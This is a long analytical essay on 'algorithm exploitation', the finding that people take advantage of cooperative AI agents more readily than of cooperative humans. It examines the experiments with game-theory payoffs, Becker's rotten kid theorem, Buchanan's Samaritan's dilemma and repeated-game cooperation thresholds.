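# Whether trustworthy and benevolent AI is enough when people respond strategically

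## The claim, its terms and the games behind it

Algorithm exploitation is people's tendency to take advantage of a cooperative AI agent more readily than of a cooperative human. An AI agent here is software that makes its own choices when dealing with people, such as when driving a car or negotiating a price. In *Algorithm exploitation*, which begins with the example of a traffic jam, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) reported the effect from nine online experiments and drew a lesson from it for AI policy.

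A driver is crawling out of the city for the weekend, and up ahead a car wants to join from a side road. The driver can stop and let it in, or push on and leave the favour to somebody further back. Now suppose that the waiting car drives itself and has no passengers. The authors' university described the outcome flatly in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), its press release on the study: people at the wheel make room for each other, and would refuse the same courtesy to a car that drives itself. (Nobody in the study drove anything. The participants chose between two symbols on a screen for small sums of money, so the road is an illustration, and what happens in real traffic is a separate question.)

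In the same release Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the study's senior author, said that everyone was excited about benevolent and trustworthy AI, but that "fixing the AI is not the whole story". She added that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". Refusing to make room for an autonomous car is a small act of self-interest, but if every driver refuses, the autonomous cars back up on the side roads and transport gets no easier.

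Karpus and colleagues aimed this claim at two sets of policies. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles from a conference on beneficial AI. The principles call for research that creates "beneficial intelligence", for AI systems whose goals and behaviour align with human values, and for technology that benefits as many people as possible. The second was the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), in which a group of outside experts held that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements, including technical safety and accountability.

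Both documents set out how AI should treat people, but neither contains a rule for the people who interact with it. The ninth Asilomar principle comes closest because it mentions misuse, but it places the responsibility on designers and builders. One European requirement, that people must be aware they are interacting with an AI system, sensibly protects them against deception but also gives would-be exploiters the one fact they need. Karpus and colleagues called the omission a "blind spot" and warned that people could more easily decide to exploit AI if industry and legislators make it publicly known that it will be benevolent by default. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises a version of this concern, warning that exploitation "may become the rule" if AI systems are required to cooperate with each individual user.

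### Dispositions, strategies and people's replies

An AI agent is trustworthy if people can rely on it to do what it is supposed to do and what it says it will do. The European experts used the word more broadly, to include law and ethics. An agent is benevolent if it aims at the good of the people it deals with, including those who are not its users. A benevolent self-driving car, for example, aims at the good of the cyclist and the driver behind as well as the passenger. An agent can have either quality without the other. A debt-collecting program that does exactly what it announces is trustworthy but not especially benevolent. A well-meaning assistant is not trustworthy if it often forgets its instructions.

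Benevolence is a disposition, meaning what an agent aims at, while a strategy is a rule for how the agent acts depending on what others do. Agents with the same disposition can follow different strategies. For example, two self-driving cars could have the same concern for everybody on the road. One brakes for anybody who edges out in front of it, while the other takes its turn unless it has to brake to avoid a collision. A driver who knows both cars will soon learn to edge out in front of the first.

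That car is an unconditional cooperator, meaning that it cooperates whatever the other party does or has done. A conditional cooperator cooperates with those who cooperate, and withdraws from or penalises those who do not. Deroy's "cooperative no matter what" describes a strategy, unconditional cooperation, while "benevolent" describes a disposition. Her argument needs a reason to link the two, because a benevolent machine is not by definition an unconditional cooperator.

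A strategic response is a person's choice of how to act based on what they expect the machine to do, and the machine's own behaviour does not by itself determine that choice. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an artificial agent can follow a cooperative strategy while the humans around it see it as having a weaker claim to be treated the same way in return. Karpus and colleagues offered one reason to expect this. Some theories hold that people cooperate partly because mild punishments keep them in line, such as a twinge of guilt or an angry look from another driver, and a self-driving car cannot give them an angry look.

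Exploitation means choosing the selfish option while knowing or expecting that the other party cooperates, and leaving that party worse off as a result. Both conditions are required, so the definition excludes several behaviors that look like exploitation from the outside.

Mistrust is the most important of these. A mistrustful person expects the machine to defect, the game theory term for choosing the uncooperative option. A mistrustful driver closes the gap to protect herself because she thinks the robot car will barge in anyway, and she would stop doing so if the car were more reliable. An exploiter closes the gap because he is confident that the car will wait, and a more reliable car would make him more confident. People cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, a shortfall referred to here as the machine penalty, whatever its cause. Because both drivers behave the same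 way, observing the penalty alone cannot show which motive is behind it. According to LMU Munich, Bahador Bahrami, another of the senior researchers, said that the biggest worry in his field had been that people would not trust machines. If mistrust were the only problem, making AI trustworthy would come much closer to solving it.

Over-reliance is a different failing from exploiting a machine's benevolence. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a car that still needs supervision has overestimated what the car can do. Much one-sided use of machines is also harmless. A person who asks a chatbot to reword the same letter ten times relies on more patience than any human colleague would show, but does no significant harm to anyone. Karpus and colleagues conceded something similar, writing that exploiting an AI with no feelings to hurt may be rational in many situations.

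### The four games

Karpus and colleagues used four standard games to separate exploitation from mistrust. The games come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each participant played one game, once, with one partner, so these were one-shot games. In repeated games, the same partners meet many times and can reward or punish each other for past choices. Participants earned two US cents per point.

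In Trust, one player moves first. She can decline to deal, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then either returns the trust, which gives each player 70 points, or abuses it, taking 100 and leaving the first player with nothing. In the other three games, both players choose at the same time. Where their choices differ, the table lists the cooperating player's points first.

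| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Neither cooperates | Joint totals, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 70 / 70 | 0 / 100 | 30 / 30 | 140, 100, 60 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70 / 70 | 0 / 100 | 30 / 30 | 140, 100, 60 |
| Chicken | 70 / 70 | 20 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 140, 120, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100 / 100 | 0 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 200, 50, 100 |

A player's best response is the choice that earns the most, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is always to defect: 100 beats 70 against a cooperator, and 30 beats 0 against a defector. The second player in Trust has the same temptation, 100 against 70, but she already knows her partner has cooperated. In Chicken, the best response is to press on against someone who gives way (100 against 70) and to give way to someone who presses on (20 against 0). In Stag Hunt, it is to match the partner,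 because cooperating with a cooperator earns 100 while defecting earns 50, and cooperating with a defector earns nothing.

A player usually has to guess what her partner will do. Let *p* be the probability that the partner cooperates, and suppose the player cares only about her own points. In Chicken, cooperating earns her 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 100*p*, so defecting is better when *p* is above 0.4. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 100*p* on average and defecting always earns 50, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever *p* is. Guaranteeing that the machine will cooperate raises *p* to 1, and the effect on selfish people depends on the game. It gives them a reason to exploit the machine in Chicken and to cooperate with it in Stag Hunt, but doesn't change their choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

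The same arithmetic makes it possible to distinguish the two motives. A selfish player who mistrusts machines should defect against them in Stag Hunt but give way to them in Chicken, whereas an exploiter defects in Chicken and has nothing to gain from defecting in Stag Hunt. Karpus and colleagues also used Stag Hunt to test whether people just like to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator in that game wins 50 to 0 but earns 50 points less than she would have by cooperating, so only somebody who cares more about winning than about earning would do it.

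When one player exploits the other, the exploiter gains less than the partner loses, so their joint total falls. In both Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiter gains 30 points and the partner loses 70, which reduces the total from 140 to 100. In Chicken, the exploiter also gains 30 but the partner loses 50, which reduces the total from 140 to 120. In money, the exploiter gains 60 cents in all three games, while the partner loses $1.40 in the first two and $1.00 in Chicken.

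This loss depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose, and exploitation doesn't always reduce the players' combined total. Karpus and colleagues also designed a fifth game, Reciprocity, in which the player who moves last can either keep four stars and leave the partner none, or give each player two. The total is four stars either way, so exploitation hurts the partner without reducing what the pair earns together.

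A larger complication is that a joint total is meaningful only if both players' points matter to somebody. In most of the experiments, participants read that their own points would be converted into money, but read nothing about what the AI's points would become. If we count only the points paid out to a person, exploiting the AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the total from 70 to 100. The AI's loss affects someone only if the AI has a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Two of the experiments came closer to this by telling participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented.

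### The argument in steps

Deroy and her colleagues did not lay their reasoning out formally, but it fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. The machine cooperates whatever others do, and people know it.
2. People exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate.
3. This costs other people something, or shrinks the joint result.
4. Good dispositions in the machine do not by themselves prevent it.

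Therefore good dispositions in the machine are not enough.

The conclusion is modest. It allows that good dispositions may be necessary, and even the most important thing to get right. A few kinds of encounter in which all four premises hold would be enough to establish it, although how much a legislator should care depends on how common those encounters are. LMU Munich also published a bolder claim, that benevolence may backfire. Showing that it does requires evidence that people would have done better with a less benevolent machine, and the four premises don't provide that comparison. An exploited car that reaches its destination late may still be better for everyone than an aggressive one that causes accidents. The paper itself keeps to the modest claim that unconditionally fair and cooperative machines fall short of making interactions more moral and mutually advantageous.

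The first premise combines a claim about machines with a claim about people's beliefs, so it needs two kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether a machine keeps giving way when pushed, and they can ask or watch people to learn what they think it will do. The 2021 experiments support the premise less strongly than Deroy's wording suggests. The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate about as often as human players had cooperated with one another, and told most participants that developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in much the way people are. Participants therefore faced a machine with roughly human habits, which sometimes defected, rather than one that always cooperates. People can also overestimate how readily a machine will yield. If a driver goes ahead, sure that the robot car will yield, and it does not, they end up in the bottom corner of Chicken,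 where neither gets anything.

Testing the second premise, that people exploit a machine they expect to cooperate, requires recording both what each person chose and what they expected. In the first eight experiments, Karpus and colleagues asked participants what they chose, what they expected the partner to choose, and how sure they were, on a scale from 50% (a random guess) to 100%. They did not pay participants for accurate predictions. Payment can tempt people to hedge, for instance by cooperating while betting that the partner will defect, so that one of the two pays out. But without payment, people have less reason to think hard about their answer. The researchers replied that they asked about human and AI partners in the same way, so any carelessness should affect both sides of the comparison.

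Exploitation counts as *algorithm* exploitation when people take advantage of machines more often than they take advantage of each other. The argument does not strictly need this comparison. If people exploited both equally often, the four premises could still hold, and the lesson would be the older one that kindness alone does not keep selfish people honest. The comparison adds a reason to think that rules and habits which work well enough among humans will work less well with machines. The 2021 experiments did find more exploitation of AI partners in several games, but a later study from the same group, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tempers that result and concludes that algorithm exploitation is not a cross-cultural phenomenon. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* offers some support from modelling. It describes an evolutionary model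 in which a population that adapts its behaviour lives among artificial agents with fixed habits. The population became less cooperative when the artificial agents seemed cooperative enough. Such a model shows that the pattern can arise from incentives alone, without any special contempt for machines, but not how often people behave that way.

Supporting the third premise requires tracing the loss from the machine to its principal, or to third parties such as the drivers stuck behind the car at the junction. Points in a laboratory game cannot settle who loses. Karpus and colleagues acknowledged this, listing among their study's limits that money for an institution is not the same as a benefit to a particular person, and they asked for experiments in which the AI's payoff truly matters to someone else. Where no one is found to lose, what looked like exploitation was harmless use, and the argument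 does not apply.

The fourth premise depends most on how its terms are defined. An objector can say that a machine that aimed at everybody's good would take account of the queue building up behind it and stop giving way to people who never give way in return. On this view, an AI that lets people exploit it lacks foresight, and the remedy is more benevolence, intelligently applied. Karpus raised the practical question himself when he asked whether a polite car that nobody lets in should become less polite in order to be useful. The objection has force, but it supports much of Deroy's point, because a change of strategy is what protects the machine. A designer who has made a machine benevolent must still choose its strategy, and a rule that obliges it to accommodate each user would prevent the better choice. It would help to compare equally well-disposed machines that follow different strategies,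 measuring how people treat each of them and how everyone fares.

Such a comparison might also favour the pushover. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a game in which people choose whether to act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and others can see which AI they have chosen. Under some conditions, a few people who are willing to cooperate if others do will adopt the moral AI, and their visible commitment induces other conditional cooperators to cooperate too. Outside those conditions, the effect can fail because nobody adopts the moral AI. Where it works, the inability to defect achieves something good intentions could not, because other people can see the restriction but cannot see intentions. This counts against the second and fourth premises for people who wanted to cooperate all along and lacked only the assurance that others would. For someone who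 simply prefers 100 points to 70, however, that assurance removes the last risk in taking the 100.

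## When benevolence makes selfish people behave well

A serious argument from economics challenges the fourth premise, that good dispositions in the machine do not by themselves prevent exploitation. In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued that one sufficiently generous person can get everyone around them to behave well, however selfish they are. A year later James Buchanan, another economist, described how generosity can make people behave worse. Neither was writing about machines, but both imagined the situation the premise describes, in which selfish people respond strategically to a benevolent party whose good intentions nobody doubts.

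### The rotten kid theorem

In *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), which is mainly about families, Becker imagined a head of the family who cares about the other members enough to give money to all of them. He concluded that the others, even if they are selfish or envious, will do whatever makes the family as a whole richest. He called this the rotten kid theorem, a name he credited to the Barro family.

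Suppose Tom and Rosa hold 50 each, and a benevolent party is about to add 100 and divide it so that they end up with equal amounts. If nothing else happens, each ends with 100. Tom then sees a chance to gain 10 by doing something that costs Rosa 30. He would hold 60 and she would hold 20, so the benevolent party would give him 30 and her 70, and each would end with 90. Tom does not care about Rosa at all, but he declines because he would end with 90 instead of 100.

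The benevolent party only has to keep levelling for Tom's share to shrink along with the total. It does not have to threaten or punish him, or even find out what he did. Becker stressed that the head of the family needs no power over what the others do. In his version, a selfish member can give up an amount *b* so that another member gains *c*. If *c* is larger than *b*, the family is richer, and the head passes on enough of the gain to leave the selfish member better off. So selfish people will make sacrifices for each other as well as refrain from theft.

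This does not protect Rosa from everything. If Tom could gain 30 by costing her 10, the total would rise to 220 and he would go ahead. Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, makes the same point about a child who kicks his sister: he does it only when it is efficient, which means that his gain outweighs her loss. (In the example Rosa has little to complain of, since the levelling leaves her with 110 as well.)

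Becker extended the reasoning from families to charity by treating a giver and all the recipients as a synthetic family. The theorem therefore challenges the fourth premise, because an AI agent could be a giver even though it isn't a parent. If Becker is right, a generous enough agent would not need to defend itself.

### The conditions for the theorem

*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) argues that the result fails once a model makes "slight concessions toward realism". Three conditions matter most.

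The benevolent party has to move last. If it had paid out 50 each in advance, Tom and Rosa would both have held 100, and Tom would then have taken his 10, ending with 110 and leaving her with 70. Becker did not discuss the order of moves. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) credits the point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who made it in 1977 by citing King Lear, who learned what his daughters were like only after giving them everything.

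The benevolent party also has to control enough resources. Suppose the fund were 10 instead of 100. If Tom behaves, he and Rosa each end with 55. If he takes his 10, he holds 60 and Rosa holds 20, and giving her the whole fund only brings her up to 30. The benevolent party cannot take anything away from Tom, so he keeps his 60. More generally, a fund of *F* leaves Tom with 50 + *F*/2 if he behaves, which is more than 60 only when *F* is more than 20. Bergstrom avoids this problem in his formal version by assuming that the head is rich enough to give something to every member, whatever they have done.

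Finally, the benevolent party has to be able to transfer everything that matters. In the example with the fund of 100, suppose Tom can take time off that is worth 15 to him but reduces his earnings by 20. That leaves 180 to share instead of 200, so Tom and Rosa each end with 90 in money instead of 100. Tom also has the time off, which brings his total to 105, so he takes it even though it is worth less than the lost earnings. The benevolent party can equalise their money but cannot transfer any of Tom's time off to Rosa. If it could observe the time off and count it as 15, it would give Tom less money. Each would then end with the equivalent of 97.5, which is less than the 100 Tom gets by working, so he would work.

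Counting everything is not always enough either. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed that the theorem depends on what economists call transferable utility, meaning roughly that the benevolent party can convert one person's well-being into another's at a fixed rate. He found the exact form that people's preferences must take. The well-being of person *i* has to equal

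*A*(*a*) × *x*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ(*a*),

where *x*ᵢ is what the person has to spend and *a* is the list of everything that the members of the family have done. The term *B*ᵢ can differ from person to person, so Tom may enjoy something that Rosa hates. But *A* has no subscript, so what people do may change the value of an extra dollar only if it changes it equally for everyone.

When this condition fails, a selfish person can make it less expensive for the giver to improve his well-being, which Dijkstra describes as manipulating a price. If he stops working, he becomes poorer and an extra dollar helps him more, so a giver who cares about his well-being will buy more of it. The condition is not always necessary. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) identifies cases in which children can manipulate this price and still do best by serving the family, provided that the parent treats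 one child's well-being as a substitute for another's.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Becker counted insurance among the benefits of a generous family head. If a disaster halves one member's income, the head makes up part of the loss, so the whole family shares it. But people can also cause such losses themselves.

Suppose now that Tom and Rosa have 60 each, and a helper will later use another 60 to even out whatever they have left. If both save, each ends with 90. But Tom can first spend his 60 on something worth only 40 to him. He then has nothing left while Rosa has 60, so the helper gives him the entire fund. Tom ends with 100 (40 from his purchase and 60 from the helper) and Rosa with 60, so the total falls from 180 to 160. Tom would not have paid 60 for something worth 40 without the helper, so the prospect of help caused the waste.

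Rosa can do the same sum. If both spend, the helper gives each of them 30, and each ends with 70. The table lists Tom's result first.

| | Rosa saves | Rosa spends |
|---|---|---|
| Tom saves | 90 / 90 | 60 / 100 |
| Tom spends | 100 / 60 | 70 / 70 |

Tom does better by spending whatever Rosa does. He gets 100 instead of 90 if she doesn't spend, and 70 instead of 60 if she does. The same is true for Rosa, so the helper has created a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who had no conflict before. Each now has a reason to become needy, and if both are selfish, their total drops to 140.

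The helper moved last and had enough money to level what they held, but it failed the third condition because it could not redistribute what Tom had already enjoyed. It could still have counted that enjoyment by giving 40 to Tom and 20 to Rosa, so that each had 80 in all, and Tom would then have done better to save. But he would have had only 40 left to live on while Rosa had 80, and not many people would call that benevolent.

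*The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) extended Becker's model from one period to two and found the same kind of waste. The term "Samaritan's dilemma" comes from Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. In a ProMarket column's retelling, the Samaritan gives money to a man who takes it and does not work. She could get him to work by refusing to help, but she would have to watch him go hungry in the meantime. Buchanan thought most people no longer had the "strategic courage" to refuse. They had become "soft" and compared only the immediate harms and benefits.

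### Why it pays to be able to help less

The helper in the example would do better if it could bind itself in advance. Suppose it commits to giving each person 30, whatever they do. Tom now ends with 90 if he saves and 70 if he spends, so he saves, and Rosa does too. The helper hands out the same 60 as before and gets the result it wanted. Any firm promise to give less than 50 to a person who has spent everything would also work, because 40 plus anything below 50 is less than the 90 Tom gets by saving. If Tom believes the promise, he saves, and the helper never has to carry it out.

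The hard part is getting Tom to believe the promise. Once he has spent his money, keeping the promise cannot bring the money back, and a helper that cares about him will want to give him the full 60. Tom can predict this, so the more the helper cares, the less he has to worry about. To commit, the helper has to give up the option of rescuing him later, or attach a penalty large enough that it will not use that option.

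Some of Buchanan's remedies do this by taking the decision away from the person who would have to watch the suffering. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, list institutions that avoid personal involvement in welfare among his recommendations, alongside an ethic of individual responsibility. Sescon (2016) describes another remedy, delegating the decision to an agent instructed to follow norms chosen beforehand. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* examines a private association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, and concludes that private rules like the association's can mitigate the problem.

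Becker's theorem requires the giver to act after everyone else, while Buchanan's dilemma calls for her to act first. Dijkstra worked out when each order works. A giver who moves first can get her best outcome only if what the selfish person does afterwards affects, on balance, nobody but himself. Tom's overspending meets this condition because, once the gift is fixed, only he loses by it. A giver who moves last can get her best outcome only if the selfish person cannot manipulate the price of his own well-being. That was true in the first example, where Tom's only temptation was to take money from Rosa. If Tom can both overspend and take from Rosa, neither order works, because he has a reason to waste his own money if the giver waits and is free to take Rosa's if she pays early.

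### What repetition changes

Dijkstra's results are for a single encounter, and he noted that altruism occurs mostly in ongoing relations. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody hands out a gift at the end, so only her partner's behavior in later rounds can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating even after the other player defects. With the payoffs that Karpus and colleagues used, defecting against it earns 100 points in every round, while cooperating earns 70. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects earns 300 points more than one who always cooperates.

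Now suppose that the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Three payoffs matter. *T*, the temptation, is what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator (100). *R*, the reward, is what each earns when both cooperate (70). *P*, the punishment, is what each earns when both defect (30). Let δ be the chance, after each round, that the same two players will meet for another one. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn

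*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round earns *T* once. From then on her partner defects, her own best response is to defect too, and she can expect

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

*R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*,

and collecting the terms in δ gives

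δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 30/70 ≈ 0.43.

Putting off the defection until later does not help her, because she faces the same comparison in every round.

This threshold is low, since a game with δ at 0.43 lasts 1.75 rounds on average. If each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a selfish player expects to earn 140 points by cooperating and 130 by defecting. If the chance is 25%, cooperating earns about 93 and defecting 110, so a selfish player defects.

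The formula does assume that the partner notices every defection and remembers it. Suppose instead that it registers each defection only with probability *q*, and otherwise carries on cooperating as if nothing had happened. The same kind of calculation then gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R* + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

When *q* is 1, this is the earlier formula. The threshold rises to 0.6 when the partner registers half of the defections, and to about 0.88 when it registers one in ten. When *q* is zero, the partner in effect cooperates unconditionally, and no chance of meeting again is high enough.

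Buchanan raised another problem. Suppose an agent tries to maximize the two players' combined points in the present round only. If its partner defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 100 when the agent cooperates and 60 when it defects too. In Chicken, the totals are 120 and 0. The agent will therefore cooperate in both games whatever its partner does. This is the link between benevolence and unconditional cooperation that Deroy's argument needed but did not supply, though it does not hold in Stag Hunt, where the total is higher when both players defect than when only one does. A threat to withdraw cooperation would be useful if the partner believed it, but this agent has no reason to carry it out once the partner has defected. A more far-sighted agent might withdraw anyway, for the sake of people who will hear about it and behave better.

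### Which conditions an AI agent is likely to meet

Unlike Becker's head of the family, most AI agents that deal with strangers have no fund to share out afterwards. A self-driving car that lets another driver in cannot take the minutes that driver saved and give them to the drivers behind. In the games that Karpus and colleagues used, the AI had no move left after a person exploited it. Their results therefore do not contradict Becker's theorem, which offers no protection in such situations.

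An AI agent could come closer to meeting his conditions if it divided something valuable after people had acted. For example, it might share out a sales team's year-end bonus pool to level their pay. A salesman who poached a colleague's customer by offering a ruinous discount would then shrink his own bonus. But the agent would still face the time-off problem, because it can level pay but not effort. It would probably need a fixed rule for effort and some discretion over the rest, and the staff would look for ways to get matters that belong under one treated under the other.

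Committing to a rule should be easier for software than for people. A program with a fixed rule won't give in because Tom is penniless, and Buchanan's Samaritan could delegate her decision to such a program. But the people it deals with have to know the rule and believe it, and the program's principal can usually change it. The commitment is only as firm as the company that runs the program, which might make an exception if Tom complains. An AI agent can also commit to the wrong rule. The "moral AI" that can only cooperate, for example, cannot make the one threat that would work on selfish people.

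According to ProMarket, Buchanan assumed that the Samaritan gets no satisfaction from giving itself. If she did, she might be content to support a man who never works. She would then face no dilemma, but the one-sidedness that bothered Buchanan would continue with nobody trying to end it. A developer who judges an assistant only by how pleased its user is builds a similar agent, one with no reason to limit its help even when that help leaves someone else worse off.

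Whether repetition helps depends on who counts as the partner. A driver may never meet the same self-driving car twice, which puts δ close to zero. But she may meet the same company's software every morning, and if its cars shared a record of who had cut in on them, δ would be high. When the same person uses an assistant every day, δ is high, but *q* is zero if the assistant keeps no record between conversations. A small *q* would be enough if people are very likely to return. For someone who is 99% likely to return after each encounter, the formula requires a *q* of less than 0.01, so an agent that registered one defection in a hundred, and then stopped cooperating for good, would give a selfish person reason to cooperate.

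## Whether people take advantage of cooperative machines

When strangers deal with each other only once, nobody redistributes the gains afterwards and neither can retaliate later. A cooperative partner's only protection is the other person's conscience, or whatever else makes people decent to strangers. That protection often works among humans, but the second premise of Deroy's argument, that people exploit a machine they expect to cooperate, implies that it works poorly for machines.

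Karpus and colleagues tested this in nine experiments in 2019 and 2020 with 1,975 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each one 50 cents plus up to $2 from the game.

### Separating exploitation from mistrust

Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, but had not established why. Karpus and colleagues proposed two competing hypotheses, mistrust and exploitation. Mistrust seemed likely because other researchers had found that people mistrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing them make better forecasts than their own. Both hypotheses could be true, with each explaining part of the difference in cooperation.

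Asking people to predict what their partner will do separates mistrust from exploitation. If mistrust is the whole explanation, fewer people should predict cooperation from an AI than from a human, and those who do predict it should treat the AI as well as they would a human. If exploitation is the whole explanation, people should predict the same behaviour from both partners, and the gap in cooperation should appear among those who predicted cooperation. Somebody who has just defected might claim to have expected the worst, so in most roles half of the participants predicted before choosing and half afterwards. The order made no difference to how they chose.

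The table shows the results of the first four experiments as percentages, with the figure for a human partner before the figure for an AI.

| Game | Predicted that the partner would cooperate | Cooperated | Cooperated, among those who predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56 / 55 | 74 / 78 | 91 / 86 |
| Trust, second player | 79 / 83 | 75 / 34 | 80 / 35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59 / 52 | 49 / 36 | 71 / 54 |
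| Chicken | 67 / 70 | 69 / 56 | 73 / 57 |
| Stag Hunt | 78 / 79 | 86 / 80 | 98 / 91 |

The largest gap is among second players in Trust. When the partner was human, 55 of the 73 players who had been trusted returned the trust, compared with only 26 of 77 when the partner was an AI. Mistrust cannot explain the difference, because these players already knew that their partner had cooperated. Most were not surprised by the AI's trust either, since 83% had predicted it.

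In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mistrust may explain a small part of why people cooperated less with the AI than with a human. Somewhat fewer people predicted that the AI would cooperate, although the difference could easily be chance in groups of about 100. The published counts suggest that if the people facing an AI had been as optimistic as those facing a human, and had otherwise behaved as they did, about 38% or 39% of them would have cooperated instead of 36%. Pessimism therefore accounts for roughly three of the 13 percentage points between the two groups. Nearly all the rest comes from people who expected the AI to cooperate and defected anyway.

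Chicken is a harder test for the mistrust hypothesis, because mistrust of the AI should have raised cooperation there. Instead, cooperation fell from 69% with a human to 56% with the AI. Most of the fall came from people who expected the AI to give way. But people who expected the AI to press on also gave way slightly less often than people who expected the same of a human (16 of 30, compared with 21 of 34). These groups are too small for the difference to mean much, but if it is real, exploitation doesn't explain it, since these people didn't expect the machine to cooperate.

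People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a human when they had nothing to gain from exploiting their partner. This was true of first players in Trust and of players in Stag Hunt, where the difference between 86% cooperation with a human and 80% with an AI was not statistically significant. Among Stag Hunt players who had predicted that their partner would cooperate, the rate was slightly lower with an AI (91%) than with a human (98%). Karpus and colleagues attribute this to people being less confident in their prediction about the AI, which is itself a mild form of mistrust. When participants explained their choices, those who cooperated with an AI were more likely to cite their own interest, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to cite the interest of both players.

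### The Reciprocity game

Returning trust differs slightly from repaying kindness. The first player in the Trust game may cooperate only because she expects 70 points instead of 30, and a second player who suspects this might feel she owes the first player nothing. Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to remove that excuse. It has up to three decisions, and each star is worth 50 cents.

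1. Player one either ends the game or passes the move to player two.
2. Player two either ends the game or passes the move back. By passing it back she puts her own earnings at risk, and she cannot end up with more than she could have secured by stopping.
3. Player one either takes four stars and leaves player two with nothing, or gives each of them two.

Passing the move back at the second decision is therefore a pure kindness. There is also no need to ask player one for a prediction, because passing the move at the start makes sense only if they expect kindness in return.

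At the start, 86% of the people who faced a human passed the move, as did 91% of those who faced an AI. At the end, after their partner had been kind to them, 21 of 49 players (43%) split the stars with a human, but only 11 of 51 (22%) split them with an AI. Most players exploited their partner's kindness by taking everything, whether the partner was a human or an AI, but having an AI as the partner made this more common.

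### What trusting costs the machine

An AI in the role of first player in Trust can keep 30 points by refusing to deal. If it trusts, it gets 70 points when the person returns the trust and nothing otherwise. At a return rate of 34%, it can expect

0.34 × 70 ≈ 24 points,

which is less than it keeps by refusing. Trusting pays only if the return rate is above 30/70, or about 43%. A human first player faced a return rate of 75% and could expect about 53 points from the same choice.

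(The estimate of 34% rests on 77 people. The usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 24% and 45%, which would give the AI between 17 and 31 points. A very small profit is just about possible.)

The person on the other side gets 30 points if the AI refuses to trust her and about 90 on average if it trusts her. By trusting, the AI loses 6 points and she gains about 60, so the joint total rises from 60 to about 114. An AI that cared equally about both players' points would keep trusting, despite its own loss. An AI working for a principal who wanted a profit would stop, and the people who would have returned its trust would lose 40 points each because other people would not have.

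Karpus and colleagues anticipated that future machines, unlike the AI in their experiments, may learn from their own dealings with people, and may cooperate less if they learn to expect little cooperation. In the Trust game, cooperating less would make sense for an AI that learned only from its own earnings.

### How firm the 2021 results are

The Trust result is strong. The gap is 41 percentage points, and chance would produce one that large less than once in a million experiments. The evidence is much weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where the gaps are about 13 points each. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the probability that chance alone would produce the result. They reported 2.8% for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.5% for Chicken, both below the customary limit of 5%. The ordinary two-tailed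 test doubles those figures to about 5.5% and just over 5%, slightly above the limit. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the hypothesis predicted a direction. But the researchers listed no preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis made before data collection, for the first four experiments. They did preregister the other five, including Reciprocity, whose result stays below 5% with either test.

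Experiments 5 to 8 repeated Trust and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. Half of the participants read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented, and the other half read nothing about how it reasoned. People again expected no less cooperation from it than from a human, and they again exploited it in Trust. In Chicken, more people gave way than before. Karpus and colleagues attributed this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, which they thought plausible during the COVID-19 pandemic. All 636 participants faced an AI, so the comparison figures for play with humans came from 2019, before the pandemic.

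The choice of participants may have widened the gap. Another team had found that workers on Mechanical Turk tend to favour each other, and the human partner in these games was a fellow worker, so some of the extra cooperation with humans may have been loyalty to colleagues. Nearly half of the people who logged in failed the comprehension tests and could not continue. Those who remained understood the payoffs better than average and perhaps noticed the profitable choice more easily.

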